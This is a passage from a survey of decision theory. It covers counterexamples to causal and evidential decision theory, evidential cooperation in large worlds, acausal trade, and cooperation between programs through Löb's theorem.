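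Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more stable repair, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He then judges each act by the set that is worst for it, and buys neither box. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every set, so he still takes both boxes. Adopting a whole policy helps less. If on Tuesday he keeps to the plan that looked best on Monday, he saves the $0.20 but still buys a box, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that their game is "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it does seem more serious than Newcomb's problem. But it counts against how orthodox CDT handles unstable choices, and a causal theorist can change that part of the theory and keep two-boxing.

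### Paying a blackmailer

EDT loses money in problems where the agent learns something before she chooses. One is XOR blackmail, in which a letter demands $1,000 from a homeowner who fears $1,000,000 of termite damage. The predictor, here infallible, sends it if exactly one of these is true: she has termites, or she would pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Homeowners who would pay and homeowners who would refuse then fare as follows:

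| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Under EDT, a homeowner who receives the letter should pay, because she compares only the two cases in which it arrives. But termites are equally common among payers and non-payers, and payers lose $990 more on average. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the recipient is a stock-trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million.

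The homeowner should refuse under CDT, because paying doesn't affect the termites. She should also refuse under FDT, because a function that returns "pay" only adds cases in which she gets a letter and loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence doesn't help an EDT agent here, since she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. She also pays if she already knows she will. Only an agent who gives paying a probability of zero avoids this, because the value of paying is then undefined under EDT.

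An evidential theorist can reply that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better than those who don't. The same kind of comparison, among agents with the same information, favours one-boxing. It seems less persuasive here because the homeowner's willingness to pay is the reason she gets letters when her house is sound.

### Diluting bad news

Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because FDT also favours one-boxing without managing the news in this way. They think XOR blackmail supports the charge, and they offer another example they consider stronger because it needs no exotic predictor.

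John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds, and a light flashes in each. After heads the light is green 90% of the time and red 10% of the time, and after tails it is the reverse. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he chooses the same way every time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

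Counting the red lights in two groups of 1,000 captives shows what paying does:

| | Red lights seen by the 500 who go free | Red lights seen by the 500 who are tortured | Share of red lights followed by torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captives who pay | 145 | 945 | 86.7% |
| Captives who don't pay | 100 | 900 | 90% |

John doesn't know which round he is in. His probability of torture is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, so according to EDT he should pay if he dreads torture enough. Yet 500 captives are tortured in the group that pays and 500 in the group that doesn't. Paying only adds red lights that carry no information about the coin, which makes each red light weaker evidence of torture.

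To keep the argument from depending on disputes about self-locating belief, such as the one over Sleeping Beauty, Isaacs and Levinstein use a second coin to decide which round has a bright light and which a dim one. No two of John's experiences are then alike, and the figures above follow on all the main views. Isaacs and Levinstein also suggest a version without memory loss, which replaces John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to make the same choice.

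John's case differs from that of an EDT agent who pays not to look inside Newcomb's opaque box, because she is protecting herself from a later choice she expects to regret and he has no such choice ahead of him. An evidential theorist can still say that John should consider only what is likely given his present evidence. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same result as counting how players fare, because each player chooses once. The two methods disagree in John's case because his payment changes how often he faces the choice, and counting how captives fare gives him no reason to pay.

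### Which comparison is fair?

Schwarz retells a simpler case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

If she hears that she will win her bet, betting on the Red Sox gains her $2 and betting on the Yankees gains her $1. If she hears that she will lose, betting on the Red Sox costs her $1 and betting on the Yankees costs her $2. She should therefore always bet on the Red Sox according to EDT, and she loses an average of $0.70 a game by doing so. She should bet on the Yankees according to CDT, and she gains an average of $0.70 a game.

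Ahmed replies that EDT does not do *foreseeably* worse, because a bettor who has heard the prediction can expect more from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that measuring expectations this way amounts to judging theories by whether they agree with EDT. The original argument had seemed to rest on who actually ends up rich, and by that measure CDT does better in this case.

In Weatherson's own example, the gap doesn't depend on what a predictor tells the agent. A chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her plan, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Her payoffs are:

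| | Demon guesses correctly | Demon guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, she says "down" | 44 | 0 |

Under any theory, she should say "up" after heads. Under EDT, she should say "down" after tails, expecting the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly. She then gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Under a version of CDT that Gallow has proposed, she says "up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from her announcement, so it guesses at random, and she averages 127.

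If the payoff of 400 were below 60, EDT would earn more instead. But the agent can receive that payoff only after heads, when both theories give the same advice. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently use the argument from winnings. He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can use it, since they already judge a choice partly by its payoffs in situations other than the agent's own.

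Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, imagines a two-boxer who decides that rational agents are those who create the most wealth over the long run, regardless of how much they end up with. This measure favors two-boxing, which adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left. But it would not justify buying one of the seller's boxes, because on average the buyer would have been richer if he had declined.

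### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander complains that philosophers often call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He measures it from the standpoint of a policymaker who wants the highest average utility and could make everyone follow the same theory, perhaps through education. In his structural equations, the policymaker intervenes on the variable for the theory an agent follows, while a separate variable represents the agent's beliefs about the world.

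He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if each theory's followers have correct beliefs about the quantities the theory tells them to use, and if a theory affects people's utility only through their acts.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the probability that he predicts two-boxing if everyone has to follow CDT, minus the probability that he predicts it if everyone has to follow EDT. Provided the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favour one-boxing, the comparison is:

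Average under CDT − average under EDT = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

CDT does better if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual sums. A predictor who watches people's eye movements or neural activity might detect a change of theory almost every time. If Δ is 0.98, people earn $979,000 more on average under EDT. A predictor who goes only by age, sex and education wouldn't notice the change, so Δ is zero and everyone is $1,000 richer under CDT.

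The second predictor may still be accurate in the existing population if education affects which theory people follow. EDT then favours one-boxing because of a correlation that would not benefit people who switched to EDT. So the predictor's accuracy in the usual story does not determine which theory earns more by Sjölander's measure.

His assumption of correct beliefs is demanding. He concedes that it has a "touch of circularity" for EDT, because agents' beliefs about how each act correlates with utility partly determine how people act, which in turn affects the correlation. His version of CDT is also unusual because agents choose the act that is best for the population on average. He proposes a "personal decision theory" that instead uses each agent's own expected result, and it does better when the same act helps some people and harms others. Like CDT, it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's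 problem, and he assumes that the predictor treats followers of both theories the same way.

The model doesn't cover the twin prisoner's dilemma because its agents act independently. Extending the measure to that game would create a new problem. If a policymaker made everyone cooperate, each player would get 3 instead of 1, even if players met strangers whose choices had no connection with theirs. The population's higher payoff would therefore not show that any one player had a reason to cooperate.

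### An evolutionary contest

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates agents that interact and compete in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time.

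With these numbers, FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they average 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. Successful agents reproduce more often, and FDT comes to dominate the population. This also happens when defectors start as a large majority, as long as occasional mutations supply new FDT agents. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and do no better than the defectors.

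Topper left EDT out of the contest because of its known problems and its unpopularity. An EDT agent who believed in the same correlations would have cooperated in the same cases as an FDT agent, so this game doesn't favour FDT over EDT. His second game might have favoured FDT had he included EDT, because the players face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. FDT agents took over the population in that game within 200 generations, even when it started with none.

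The FDT agents succeed in the prisoner's dilemma because they are recognisable. An agent that gave off the same signals but always defected would average 4 against defectors, 10 against cooperators and 9.4 against FDT agents. Its overall average in the first generation would be 7.8, higher than the FDT agents' average. Topper's simulation contains no such agents, because the signals depend on an agent's actual type.

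## Cooperating with similar agents in a large universe

An agent can usually watch other people, ask them, or find out what they did before, all of which give her better evidence about them than her own choices do. She can do none of this with people so far away that no signal can pass between them and her, but in a large enough universe some of those people may think much as she does. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that she should take their values into account, because doing so is evidence that they take hers into account. This proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

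The argument starts from a variant of Hofstadter's game. Each of twenty players can either cooperate, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to her own. They cannot communicate, and the organiser tells them he chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one. If all cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all defect, each gets $5.

Let d be the probability that another player cooperates if the agent does, minus the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating costs her $5 and raises what she should expect from the others by $38 × d, so under EDT she should cooperate if d exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. With a million other players, d would only have to exceed 0.0000025, so a large number of players can make up for a weak correlation.

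In the cosmic version, the players care about what happens anywhere in the world. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 by her standards, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has plenty of it around her, along with much suffering that she could easily relieve. Each would do better by her own standards if they both helped each other's causes.

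The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The universe contains very many agents whom she cannot affect and who cannot affect her.
2. Some of them make decisions of this kind in the way she does.
3. Her choice is therefore evidence about theirs.
4. She should count this evidence when she chooses, although her choice has no influence on them.
5. Some of them have different values from hers, and each side cares about what happens where the other lives and can cheaply promote the other's values there.
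6. She should therefore act on a compromise between her values and theirs.

Causal decision theorists can accept the other premises but reject premise 4, so under CDT she should decline to help, just as she should defect against her twin.

FDT replaces the evidence in premises 3 and 4 with logical dependence, and it is unclear whether the argument then works. Read literally, FDT gives agents with different preferences separate decision functions. It would therefore link the agent to exact copies, who share her values and so have nothing to trade with her, but not to the agents in premise 5. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections*, assume that supporters of FDT want it to cover near-copies too, but acknowledge that it may not.

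Premise 1 is fairly secure. Space looks almost perfectly flat, and in the simplest models a flat universe is infinite. Astronomers' measurements aren't precise enough to rule out a slight curvature that would make it finite, but ECL needs only a very large number of agents. An infinite number would make total gains hard to compare. If infinitely many agents each gain $1 or each gain $10, the total is infinite in both cases, so ordinary arithmetic doesn't favour the larger gain. Nguyen and Aldred reply that any view that adds up value across an infinite universe has this problem, and that several of the leading proposals for solving it do favour the larger gain.

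### What each type gains and loses

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) builds a mathematical model of the argument. He divides agents into types according to their values and their opportunities to promote their own and other types' values. He assumes that agents of the same type act alike and that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all agents. The second assumption suits someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness across the universe.

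Write n for the number of agents, p(s | t) for the credence of an agent of type t that any given other agent is of type s, and u(s, t) for the utility that an agent of type s produces for type t. The formula is:

Expected utility for type t = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × [the sum, over all types s, of p(s | t) × u(s, t)]

The first term is what the agent achieves for her own values, and the rest is what she expects from everyone else. When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, so she values her options almost entirely for what they indicate about other agents.

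The agents of her own type are among those others. If she compromises, she should expect them to compromise too, and her values lose the effort they would have made. So when n is large, a compromise benefits type t if:

the sum, over all other types s, of p(s | t) × (what an agent of type s adds for type t by compromising) > p(t | t) × (what an agent of type t gives up by compromising)

In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two types of agent. An agent can produce 3 for her own type and nothing for the other, or compromise and produce 2 for each. Suppose each agent thinks any other agent is equally likely to be of either type, and all of them make the same choice. With one other agent, compromising is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to her and not compromising is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. With ten others, compromising is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 and not compromising is worth 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18.

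The types need not be equally common. If q is her credence that another agent is of the other type, then with a great many agents she expects to gain 2q and lose 1 − q per agent, so the compromise is worthwhile when q exceeds one third.

### When partners are rare

Agents can gain more when they can choose how much to help. How quickly these gains shrink as partners become rarer depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein first considers square-root returns, where four times the resources produce twice the utility. Suppose both types have the same credence q that another agent is of the other type, and let p = 1 − q. The gain follows in four steps:

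1. Each agent has one unit of resources. If she produces a for her own type and b for the other, then a² + b² = 1.
2. Each type expects p × a + q × b from every other agent.
3. This is largest when b/a = q/p, and it then equals √(p² + q²). Without the compromise, each type expects only p.
4. The proportional gain is therefore √(1 + (q/p)²) − 1, which is about q²/2 when q is small.

The gain falls with the square of q because the credence affects it twice. An agent who thinks the other type is rare expects to have few partners, and since those partners think *her* type is rare, each does little for her. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the "(a)causal" agent described earlier, had noticed this "double decrease" in 2017.

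Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. The best compromise gives the other type a share q of every agent's resources, but a small share of a large budget still achieves a lot. With a billion units, a tenth of the budget produces 89% as much utility as all of it. The expected gain then falls roughly in proportion to q. Treutlein's formulas give these gains over pursuing one's own values alone:

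| Credence that another agent is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units each | Logarithmic returns, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

So if only one agent in ten has the other values, ECL is almost worthless under square-root returns but still useful to rich agents under logarithmic returns. Treutlein also assumes that all agents have the same prior over how types are distributed. He warns that dropping this assumption could shrink the gains further or undermine the whole analysis.

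### Dependency equilibria

Standard game theory does not predict these compromises. In a Nash equilibrium, the players act independently and each player's act is best given what the others do. Under this condition, every agent in Treutlein's model pursues only her own values. He therefore uses Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which allows players to treat their own acts as evidence about what the others do.

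A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over all combinations of the players' acts. Any act with positive probability must have an expected utility, conditional on performing it, at least as high as that of any of the player's other acts. Conditional expected utility is undefined for an act with probability zero, so the definition uses a sequence of distributions that give every act positive probability and converge to the distribution in question. It then compares the limits of the acts' conditional expected utilities.

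Mutual cooperation in the twins' game meets the condition:

1. Let both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. The mixed outcomes have probability zero.
2. Given that a player cooperates, the other is certain to cooperate, so cooperating is worth 3.
3. Given that she defects, the other is certain to defect, so defecting is worth 1.
4. As ε approaches zero, the distribution approaches certain cooperation, and cooperating remains better throughout.

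Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If each player independently cooperates with a tiny probability δ, defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4δ and cooperating has one of 3δ.

Spohn proved that in two-player games, any outcome at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends this theorem to many players who are unsure of each other's types. The proof uses suitable beliefs for the players. Each is certain that the others will play their part in the outcome if she plays hers, and thinks they will all revert to the Nash equilibrium if she deviates. Deviating then gives her at most her Nash payoff, which is no more than she gets from the outcome.

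As a result, the concept rules out very little. A compromise that gives one type nearly all the gains is a dependency equilibrium, and so is having no compromise. The theorem shows that each of these outcomes has some coherent set of beliefs that would support it. But a real agent needs to know which beliefs she ought to have, and Treutlein accepts that she can't learn this from dependency equilibria.

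### Choosing a compromise without negotiating

Distant agents cannot negotiate, so each has to guess which compromise the others will choose. Oesterheld recommends that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. Treutlein proves that, when their options vary smoothly, agents who use different weights miss possible gains, because some exchange would always make each of them better off. For example, suppose Alice can produce three units for Bob by giving up one of her own, and Bob can produce two for Alice by giving up two of his. If both do so, each has a net gain of one unit.

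The weights are harder to choose. Oesterheld suggests, among other options, rescaling every utility function to have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this could leave some agents worse off than if they had refused to take part. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit of utility to benefit the other by 3, and the other can do nothing useful in return. Maximizing the rescaled sum would still require the first player to make the sacrifice.

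He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises in proportion to spending on her values, while spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns in each place. If both pursue only their own values, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which raises Alice's utility to 11.3 and Bob's to 3.8.

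Treutlein hopes that agents elsewhere would settle on the same rule because it is simple and follows from a few plausible axioms. He also mentions that Google Scholar returns more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He admits that this may partly reflect John Nash's fame, which would not influence agents elsewhere.

Applying the rule also requires an assumption about what would happen without an agreement. Treutlein usually assumes that each agent would pursue her own values. If agents could instead threaten to do something worse, they might gain by making threats. In one of his examples, a player gets 2.75, less than the 3 she would have got in the Nash equilibrium.

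Partners also don't have to help each other directly. One type of agent may be able to help only a second, which can help only a third, which can help only the first. Oesterheld concludes that an agent should help cooperators even if they can do nothing for her, since her choice is also evidence about how agents who can help her will choose.

This generosity may be unstable, because a group of agents might do better by compromising only among themselves. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each without a compromise. The Nash solution gives the first two players 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. If the first two compromise only with each other, they get 5 each. An agent in their position might expect agents who reason as she does to cooperate only within the smaller group.

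In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 5 each and a third gets 15 when all three pursue their own values. The first two can get 8 each by working together, but the third then gets only 5. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so if an agreement gives the third player at least 15, the other two have a reason to leave it. Treutlein proves that a stable agreement always exists if players expect less from those outside their group, but the third player may then do worse than without cooperation.

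Lukas Gloor, who worked on ECL at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), also discussed differences in what participants can offer. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* says these differences "do not break MSR, but they make it messy" (MSR is an older name for ECL).

### Do agents who think alike want different things?

ECL requires partners who are similar enough to the agent for her choice to be evidence about theirs, but different enough to want different things. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that premises 3 and 5 fit together in this way. He thinks an agent's choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share her values than with those of agents who don't. He considers this a reason for humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences, not to rely on ECL.

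In the example where agents produce either 3 for their own type or 2 for each type, suppose an agent's choice is k times as strongly correlated with the other type's choices as with those of her own type. If q is the other type's share of all agents, the compromise is worthwhile only if 2 × q × k exceeds 1 − q. This requires k to be more than 1/2 if the two types are equally common, but only more than about 1/200 if 1% of agents share her values.

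ECL does not require strong correlations, since halving both correlations would not change the result. Nguyen and Aldred quote Oesterheld's comparison with a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1/1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, an agent may be unlikely to be correlated with any particular stranger and still be nearly certain that she is correlated with many. This answers the objection that the correlations are too small to matter, but not DiGiovanni's objection, which concerns their relative size.

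In an essay written in 2023 and published later, Jim Buhler explains why agents' values and choices might be correlated. He challenges premise 2 by arguing that accepting the same decision theory is not enough to link two agents' choices. The agents must also have seen compatible evidence and draw similar conclusions from it. A person's conclusions can depend on her mood or on who is talking to her, so even her own choices on different days may not be linked.

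Buhler then argues that a woman's choice in a prisoner's dilemma just after lunch is more likely to match her own choice before lunch than that of an unrelated alien who accepts the same decision theory. He thinks this is obvious. Likewise, when two animals look and behave the same, they usually inherited their shared features from a common ancestor and only rarely evolved them separately. If agents who decide alike mostly have a common origin, they probably have similar values too.

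Supporters of ECL reply that unrelated agents could arrive at the same way of reasoning because it is correct, or because agents who use it succeed. This is a reasonable argument that k is above zero. But agents with a common origin would arrive at it too, and would also be alike in many other ways, so k could still be very small. Whether k is too small depends on how rare the agent's values are, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

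Another worry concerns "evil twins", who decide as the agent does but want the opposite. It arose as an objection to a wager that Treutlein mentions, according to which even someone who mostly believes CDT should take ECL seriously. If EDT is right, her choice is evidence about a vast number of agents, so far more is at stake than if CDT is right. But if evil twins are as common as twins who share her values, she should expect that when she promotes her values, the like-minded twins will do the same and the evil twins will undo their work. These effects cancel out, leaving only what she causes herself. She can't compromise with the evil twins either, because whatever is good for her is bad for them.

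One answer is that she knows of at least one agent, herself, who reasons as she does and has her values, but of none who reasons as she does and has the opposite values. Another is that values probably influence how agents reason, which would make evil twins rarer than twins who share her values. However, anyone who gives this second answer accepts much of DiGiovanni's objection, since agents whose values are merely different from hers would also be less likely to reason as she does.

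### Not knowing what the others value

Buhler accepts that people should practise ECL in theory but denies that it should change their priorities, because they don't know what their partners want. An agent who guesses wrong makes a sacrifice without benefiting anyone whose choices are linked to hers. If links between choices depend on small details of mood and circumstance, she would need extraordinarily accurate simulations to find out what her partners value. Buhler thinks she would do better to spend the effort on her own goals.

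Oesterheld believes that studying biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about the values of evolved agents elsewhere. Buhler doesn't object to using this evidence to learn about agents who favour ECL in general, but he argues that the agents linked to any one person are probably an unrepresentative sample of them.

Nguyen and Aldred suggest that the agent could make a general commitment to do her best for the combined values of everyone she cooperates with, and leave the details until she or her successors know more. The commitment would also help when agents in different places have different options and may not agree on what counts as cooperating, because they could all face the same abstract decision about whether to make it. Nguyen and Aldred mention the view, in unpublished work, that the differences in options are serious enough to make ECL irrelevant,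 but they disagree.

The commitment makes it easier for agents to make similar choices, but they still have to work out whom to help. It works best for goals that many value systems share. Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future superintelligent AI systems reason well about decision theory, since they will be better able to find out what distant agents want. He thinks campaigning for one's own values is less useful, because it is evidence that agents with other values are campaigning for theirs.

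Estimates of how much ECL matters are rough. Nguyen and Aldred report that Oesterheld, in conversation, valued acting on ECL about as highly as multiplying the resources devoted to his values by 1.5 to 5. Buhler sees no reason to prioritise researching or promoting ECL. CLR's *Overview* of the subject lists work from 2017 to 2025 and states that ECL is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

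## Trade by mutual prediction

ECL depends on similarity, since the agent's choice is evidence only about strangers who reason as she does. In the other form of acausal trade, the parties can be quite different from each other. Each helps a particular partner only if it predicts that the partner will help in return.

LessWrong's reference entry *Acausal trade* describes one agent that values time and another that values space. Each may find itself in a universe with plenty of one resource and little of the other. If the first agent has plenty of space and little time, it can achieve little for itself but a great deal for the second. Both can expect to do better if each serves the other's goal whenever its own universe suits that goal.

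### Agents in separate rooms

Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series of posts, *Acausal trade*, models such exchanges with agents who are in separate rooms and never meet. Each agent exists with some probability, acts only in its own room, and can give up some of its own utility to increase another's.

Take two agents, and suppose that helping gets harder the more one has already done. An agent that has provided x units of utility to its partner pays x per unit for the next small amount, so providing b units costs b²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist and they divide the gains equally, the exchange works as follows:

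1. Each helps until one more unit would cost it 1, which is what a unit from the partner is worth to it. Each therefore provides 1 unit.
2. This costs each of them 1/2.
3. Each receives 1 unit, for a net gain of 1/2.

Now suppose each agent thinks the other is only 50% likely to exist. Each stops when the cost of another unit reaches 0.5, so it provides 0.5 units at a cost of 0.125. It expects to receive 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its expected gain is 0.125, a quarter of what it was. At 10%, the gain is 0.005. This is the same "double decrease" as in Treutlein's model of ECL.

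The terms also depend on when the agents make the deal. Armstrong considers "waiting souls" that bargain before anyone knows which agents will exist. If all are equally likely to exist, they would agree that any agent that does exist should provide a full unit, however unlikely its partner is, and the double decrease disappears. But if that probability is 10%, an agent that already knows it exists would give up 0.5 and expect to receive 0.1. It has no obvious reason to honour an agreement that it never made and that leaves it 0.4 worse off in expectation. Armstrong therefore mostly assumes that only existing agents count. Some agents may be stricter and join only if they expect to do better than with no trade, which shrinks the network further.

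Each party needs some reason to think its partner exists. According to LessWrong, one superintelligence might infer that others exist, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Each party also needs to know what its partner values, and the weaker one must be able to do something the stronger one finds worthwhile. Finally, each has to make its help conditional on the partner's policy, because an agent that helps unconditionally gives its partner no reason to help back.

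One objection is that either party could cheat at the last moment, once the other has committed. According to LessWrong, a partner able to predict the agent's choice would also predict the cheating, and so would not help.

### The regress of simulations

Making help conditional on a prediction seems to lead to an infinite regress. Suppose Alice simulates Bob to find out whether he will help. Bob decides by simulating Alice, so her simulation of Bob has to contain a simulation of Alice, which contains another simulation of Bob, and so on, without either of them ever reaching a decision.

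One way to stop the regress is to add randomness. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Every earlier program in the chain copies that result, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, the chain is about 100 programs long on average. With the payoffs from the twins' game, an opponent that always defects gets 1 + 4ε = 1.04 on average, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

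This solution does not extend easily to larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that such a program can't run more than one simulation without risking infinite recursion. If each program has to simulate two others, each of those simulations starts two more. Simulations then tend to multiply faster than chance stops them, unless ε is at least one half.

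### Cooperation by proof

The most studied solution replaces simulation with proof. It belongs to the theory of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program to play on her behalf and each program can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the 1980s, economists described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004, and the program is now called CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a player who replaces hers with any other program gets at most 1. The cooperation is fragile, because if one player adds a comment to her code, both programs defect even though the comment doesn't change what her program does.

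Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided every statement provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

It is less clear what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both programs cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any statement S for which arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Löb showed that arithmetic can then prove S itself. The argument for the two FairBots, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, is short:

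1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, then for each FairBot there is a proof that it cooperates.
3. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and would therefore cooperate. So if S is provable, S is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 use only the programs' code and elementary facts about proofs, so arithmetic can prove that conclusion.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove S. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

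The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic can prove L and prove that L is provable, so it can prove S. Since S is true if it is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is what L means. This reasoning is a proof of L, and S follows. A single finite proof covers both programs, so no regress starts.

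The result depends on what the programs try to prove. If a program cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument with "both defect" in place of S. This happens even though the program seems more cooperative than FairBot.

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, searches through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that two FairBots still cooperate if they search only proofs up to a high enough length limit. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether such programs would cooperate, and none gave both the right answer and a valid argument for it. His theorem also covers two different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

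Barasz and colleagues criticize FairBot for cooperating with programs that cooperate unconditionally, since it would score higher by defecting against them. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

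No program is best against every opponent, because any program could face an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. The proofs also don't determine which outcome the players should choose when several cooperative outcomes are possible. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Their main reasons are that real agents cannot exchange source code with perfect reliability and that the computations might be impossibly long. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly treats the theorem as a proof of concept for programs, which can be transparent to one another in a way that people can't.

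### When nobody can read the code

A program that reads its partner's code is causally linked to that code. Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their answers at the same moment. Since neither printout affects the other, a causal theorist might say that either program would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect against a cooperating FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs it has proved will cooperate.

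A causal theorist can accept this and still explain the cooperation causally. The opposing program read the code before either program printed anything, so the code influenced what it did. A player who follows CDT when choosing which program to submit will submit FairBot if she expects the other player to do so, since this gets her 3 instead of 1. Her choice of program causally affects the other program's choice, whereas in the twin case changing her policy left her twin's policy unchanged. Program equilibrium therefore answers the regress objection, but it doesn't show that agents with no causal contact can trade.

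In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when programs learn less about each other. They say a player has undetectable deviations if she can always make her program act differently without changing anything her opponent observes. They prove that if both players have such deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If two programs cooperated, either player could get 5 instead of 3 by substituting a program that looked the same but defected.

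Partial evidence may not be enough to prevent this. If one player can test the other's program only on certain inputs, the other can submit a program that passes every test but behaves differently on the rest. Agents in separate universes cannot test each other's programs at all.

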